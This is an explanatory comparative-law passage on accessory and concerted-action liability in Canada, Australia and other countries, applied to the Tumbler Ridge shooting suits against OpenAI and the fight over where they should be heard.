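Section 21 of Canada's Criminal Code makes a person a party to an offence for doing anything "for the purpose of aiding" somebody to commit it. The words resemble the American Model Penal Code, but the Supreme Court of Canada reads them differently. In R v Hibbert (1995), a man said that an armed acquaintance had forced him to lure a friend down to the lobby of the friend's building, where the acquaintance shot the friend. Chief Justice Lamer held that "purpose" means intention, not desire. Otherwise somebody who lent a getaway car for $100 could escape conviction by saying they only wanted the money.

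R v Briscoe (2010) concerns what the helper must know. Michael Briscoe drove a group to a golf course near Edmonton, where some of them raped and murdered a 13-year-old girl. He told the others to do what they wanted but not around him. The trial judge acquitted him for lack of knowledge. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order for a new trial because the judge had not considered wilful blindness, which substitutes for knowledge when someone is suspicious enough to see the need to ask but deliberately doesn't.

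A manager who suspected that flagged conversations contained attack plans and told staff not to read them would be at greater risk of liability in Canada than in the United States, where suspicion isn't enough under the Global-Tech test. Under Canadian law, the company would be a party to the offence if that manager were a senior officer who intended at least partly to benefit the company.

In tort, Canadian courts follow the English approach, which they call "concerted action". In Rutman v Rabinowitz (2018), the Ontario Court of Appeal held a businessman jointly liable for an online smear campaign because he and the person who posted it had pursued a common design. A chatbot provider with no interest in its user's aims would seldom meet that test.

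### Where to try the Tumbler Ridge suits

That difference matters in the Tumbler Ridge litigation because OpenAI wants Canadian courts to hear it. The company filed dozens of motions in San Francisco in September 2026. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes its argument that the shooting involves British Columbia's policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools, and that the province's judges and jurors are best placed to assess them. OpenAI added that the witnesses and records are in the province.

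American judges can dismiss a case if another country's courts are available and clearly more convenient. They give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of court, and they usually don't treat less favourable law abroad as a reason to keep a case.

OpenAI's argument is strong on how the shooter got her guns and what the police knew, but weaker on the central dispute, because the reviewers' notes, the executives' messages and the people who wrote them are probably mostly in California. British Columbia's decision to sue in San Francisco also weakens the company's appeal to the province's own interest. In early September the province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had abandoned mediation, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

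A move would change several things for the families:

- **Accomplice liability.** The aiding and abetting claim would probably have to become a claim of common design, and nobody alleges that OpenAI wanted the shooting.
- **Duty of care.** Negligence would be the main claim, and Canadian law on duties to strangers is mixed. In Childs v Desormeaux (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a private party owed nothing to a teenager whom a drunken guest injured on the road. Bars do owe such a duty, partly because they profit from the drinking and can monitor it. The families would compare OpenAI to a bar.
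- **Free speech.** OpenAI would lose its First Amendment defence. Canada's Charter protects expression against governments and doesn't apply directly to private lawsuits.
- **Money.** Canadian courts cap compensation for pain and suffering at C$100,000 in 1978 dollars, which is now about C$470,000, and British Columbia's wrongful-death statute doesn't compensate relatives for grief. For the parents of a dead child this may be the most important difference.

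Some of these changes could happen even if the cases stay in California, since a judge there may apply British Columbia's law to particular issues. In early December the suits were still in San Francisco, where OpenAI was also asking Judge Corley to dismiss them on the merits.

### Australia

Australian courts require more definite knowledge than English or Canadian courts. In Giorgianni v The Queen (1985), a lorry's brakes failed on a steep road in New South Wales and five people died. Prosecutors charged the man who ran the lorry as an accessory to the driver's offence, arguing that he had known of the defect or been reckless about it. The High Court quashed his conviction, holding that an accessory must intend to help and must know the essential facts, and that recklessness is not enough. Three of the judges added that deliberately failing to inquire may be evidence of knowledge but can't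 replace it. On that view, the manager with the unread flags would be guilty only if a jury concluded that the manager actually knew.

In federal cases, Australia's Criminal Code has an unusual rule that lets prosecutors prove a company's intention or knowledge by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Florida's attorney general would find that easier than proving that a particular employee intended a massacre. It would still be hard to prove such a culture at a provider that trains its model to refuse requests for help with violence.

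Australian civil law is generally as narrow as England's, except that Voller took a broad view of what counts as publishing a libel, which the High Court limited in Defteros. In University of New South Wales v Moorhouse (1975), a copyright case, the High Court held that a university had authorised illegal copying by keeping photocopiers in its library without adequate precautions. Amstrad would probably have won in Australia too, because it had no control over recorders in people's homes. In Roadshow Films v iiNet (2012), an internet provider won because it could do little about its customers' copying except disconnect them. A hosted model's provider can refuse each request, so it looks more like the university.

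### The helper's state of mind in six countries

The table gives the usual rule for a helper who does not commit the wrong directly.

| Country | Criminal law | Civil law |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Purpose, in most courts | Actual knowledge in many states, including California |
| England | Intention to assist and knowledge of the essential facts; under the 2007 Act, belief that an offence will be committed | A common design and knowledge of the essential facts |
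| Canada | Intention to assist, with knowledge or wilful blindness | A common design |
| Australia | Intention to assist and actual knowledge of the essential facts | A common design |
| Germany | Knowledge of the customer's plan, or acceptance of a very high risk | The same as in criminal law |
| France | Knowledge | Any fault that caused the damage, including carelessness |
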